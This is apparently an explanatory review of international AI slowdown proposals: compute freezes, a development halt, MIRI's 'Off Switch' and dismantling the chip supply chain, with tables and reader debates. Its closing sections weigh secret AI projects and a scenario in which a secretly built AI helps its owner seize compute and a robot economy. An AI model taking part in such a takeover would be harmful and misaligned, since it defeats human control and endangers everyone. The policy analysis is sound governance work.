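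| Rule from 2030 | Compute in 2033, relative to 2030 | Compute in 2040, relative to 2030 | Speed-up of an explosion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's growth | 100x | 10,000x | 625x |
| No new factories, and chips improve by 30% a year | 3.7x | 26x | 10x |
| No new factories, and chips don't improve | 2.5x | 3.3x | 2.3x |
| New chips only to keep the total constant | 1x | 1x | None |
| No new chips | 0.9x | 0 | No chips left |

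In 2040, even the loosest of these bans would leave a reserve hundreds of times smaller than Plan A's. The difference between 3.3x and 26x comes entirely from better chips, so an agreement meant to keep the stock of compute fixed should limit total processing power, not just factories or the number of chips.

The AI Futures Project calls one version of this "GPU arms control", in which countries would limit either how many chips they own or how many they add, as they have done with weapons. It also thinks a Plan A built on compute limits would be easier to enforce than the published version. A commenter on Davidson's Forethought post agrees that research is hard to govern and compute is relatively easy.

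Another reader, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, imagines how limits on algorithms would work in practice. An Indian company's model seems subtly smarter than its rivals, and the company hasn't published enough for others to reproduce the technique. American regulators have a staff of 200 and many other complaints to handle. By the time they make headway with their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have probably copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The reader doubts that such rules could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and trusts governments much more to control chips, fabs and EUV machines.

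This is also a problem for Davidson, whose plan requires governments to control the pace of software progress as well as ban hardware. A member of Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on *AI 2040*, prefers to let algorithms keep improving and rely on scarce compute to slow that improvement. They think this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Freezing compute at the 2030 level would not provide that much time if an explosion would already take only a year at that level. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute makes progress six times slower. By that estimate, governments would have to cut research compute about 30-fold to stretch one year into 15, and about 80-fold to stretch it into 30. Smaller cuts would be enough if governments started before AI was close to automating research.

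Negotiators also have to decide how to divide any cap between countries. A freeze in 2030 would preserve the United States' tenfold lead, while a per-person limit would favour China. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the two sides to swap arguments over robots, where China leads, and considers Plan A's robot cap the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The AI Futures Project also points out that processing power is a natural measure for chips, but robots have no equivalent. The review proposes leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two, because there is little danger at first that they could quickly rebuild fabs.

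Even some people who want the government to prepare for a slowdown oppose limits on data centres. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, cite broad bans on new data centres as an example of the poorly reasoned measures that a political backlash could produce. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking any politician who proposes a data-centre ban what it is ultimately supposed to lead to. Davidson has at least a partial answer, because he pairs his ban with a way for AI to keep improving, whereas a ban alone would provide extra time but no plan for using it.

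### Halting development but keeping the chips

Plan S stops frontier development for at least a few years. By itself, this leaves existing chips in place to run existing models, and factories could keep making more chips. A country could therefore obey Plan S and still accumulate dry tinder, unless the agreement also limited chip production.

Versions of Plan S differ in what would end the halt. The AI Futures Project mentions progress in alignment, lie detectors, uploaded human minds and enhanced human intelligence. In the version the Plan A team finds most appealing, the halt would last at least three to five years, and AI would then advance much more slowly than under Plan A.

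A halt is simpler to run than Plan A, whose regulators must keep judging which new systems are safe and could cause a catastrophe by misjudging one. Supporters compare Plan S to the restraint that countries have shown over human cloning. In the scenario, AI research becomes a similar taboo, which makes progress at least ten times slower. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that a tenfold slowdown would probably require intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance as well as a taboo, because legitimate and forbidden research are much harder to tell apart in AI than in cloning. AI good enough to enforce the ban might also arrive only shortly before it was too late for a halt to help.

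The Plan A authors doubt that a full halt, Plan S, would last. If Plan S collapsed after three years, the world would have gained time, but AI would have done much less alignment research than under Plan A. If Plan A collapsed then, the world would have a hundred times the compute. One co-author prefers Plan A mainly because of the risk of breakdown. If that risk were very low, the co-author would rate the two plans as close in value, with Plan S possibly better. Even then, the co-author would want to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangerous.

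Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, want a stricter halt. Governments would first build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, which MIRI calls an "Off Switch", and later use them to stop frontier development together. Aaron Scher, one of the researchers, argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built, so a treaty has to cover the whole world. He adds that aligning it may take a long time, and a plan to race ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to do it.

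The draft international agreement from MIRI's researchers would gather AI chips in monitored sites, but it wouldn't remove them. Inspectors could see whether anyone used the chips for banned training, but a government that expelled the inspectors would still have the chips installed, powered and connected. Having so many chips in one place would help with a large training run. It would also make them easier to switch off or destroy, so the sites reduce the danger only if somebody acts in time.

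The reserve would disappear if governments also stopped making chips, but only after about six years, when the existing ones had worn out.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), AI researcher David Krueger proposes getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. He points out that the most advanced chips come from essentially one company, TSMC, and that no single employee there knows how to make them.

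A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement describes a similar plan in more detail. China and America's allies would destroy many of the existing chips, the fabs, the best EUV machines and the equipment for building more of them. They would also disperse the engineers so that the companies lost their collective knowledge. The reader expects countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier AI again if the agreement failed. Governments could use those years to revive the deal.

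This would remove much of the reserve instead of guarding it. It would also avoid the main weakness of mutually assured compute destruction, because governments would destroy the chips at the start, while they still agreed. They would also have far less to destroy, at most about 470 million H100-equivalents in 2030 compared with 47 billion three years into Plan A.

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine gives some idea of how long rebuilding might take. Another reader in the same discussion cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype in 2025 and that the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. If the project began around 2019, as the reader thinks, it will have taken nearly a decade by then, even with experienced staff and some access to the existing supply chain. Countries that had dismantled their own industry could rebuild faster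 by rehiring people who had run it, at least in the first years, but they would have to replace many other kinds of equipment at once. The reader hasn't seen an in-depth analysis, so the figure of 10 to 20 years is only a plausible guess.

The same reader suggests a slower version, in which governments would stop the production of EUV machines and the older deep-ultraviolet ones, then shut down those in use over several years. They could also buy back AI chips and destroy them or use them for scientific simulations. New computer technology would return to roughly the level of 2005. It would be harder to win support for this than for a halt on AI alone, since it would affect every kind of computer. A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, would also restrict much more than the newest chips, covering 28-nanometre and finer technology.

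Dismantling the industry would cause a huge stock market crash. The reader who proposed it argues that Plan A would also cause a crash, perhaps 30% to 50% as large, because investors wouldn't know whether its temporary shutdown would ever end. Another reader replies that investors should care much more about losing a century of very fast growth than about losing a decade of it, and that Plan A allows a lot of growth even during the delay. They disagree partly about what a long pause is for. The proposer hopes that by 2126 the great powers will be as friendly as France and Germany are now, and that building AI will then be safer.

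### Secret projects when everyone else has little compute

One member of the Plan A team thinks that dismantling the supply chain could be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that it would make small secret projects more important. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.0002% of the world's compute in Plan A's 2033. If dismantling left only a million H100-equivalents in legitimate use, the same stock would equal a tenth of that. In the team member's example, negotiations over how to restart AI are still going on in 2040, and a secret project has improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and is a few years from automating AI research.

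A project that small would be very slow by the AI Futures Project's own estimates. It would have about 1/450 of the compute that a leading laboratory had before the deal. If each tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower, the project would need more than a century to do a year of that laboratory's work, or about 28 years at the most favourable end of the range. It would be dangerous mainly if it found much better algorithms, had hidden far more chips, or started very close to success.

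The proposer adds that the project's chips would mostly break after about five years and would be hard to replace. They also think spies would have an over 70% chance of discovering the project. In their view, governments that had blown up their own EUV machines would then very likely bomb it, and this prospect would deter such projects. Another reader objects that fear of AI might not be enough, because each country could still gain power by building something slightly stronger than the treaty allowed.

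Even a successful secret project would have little to take over in a world with few data centres and robots. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could help its owner seize a few percent of an enormous stock of compute and connect it to an existing robot economy. After dismantling, the AI would first have to build robots, factories and data centres, which other countries could see and bomb. This reply fails if the AI is so capable that it needs hardly any industry. The Plan A team member doesn't think it is obvious which world would be safer from secret projects.
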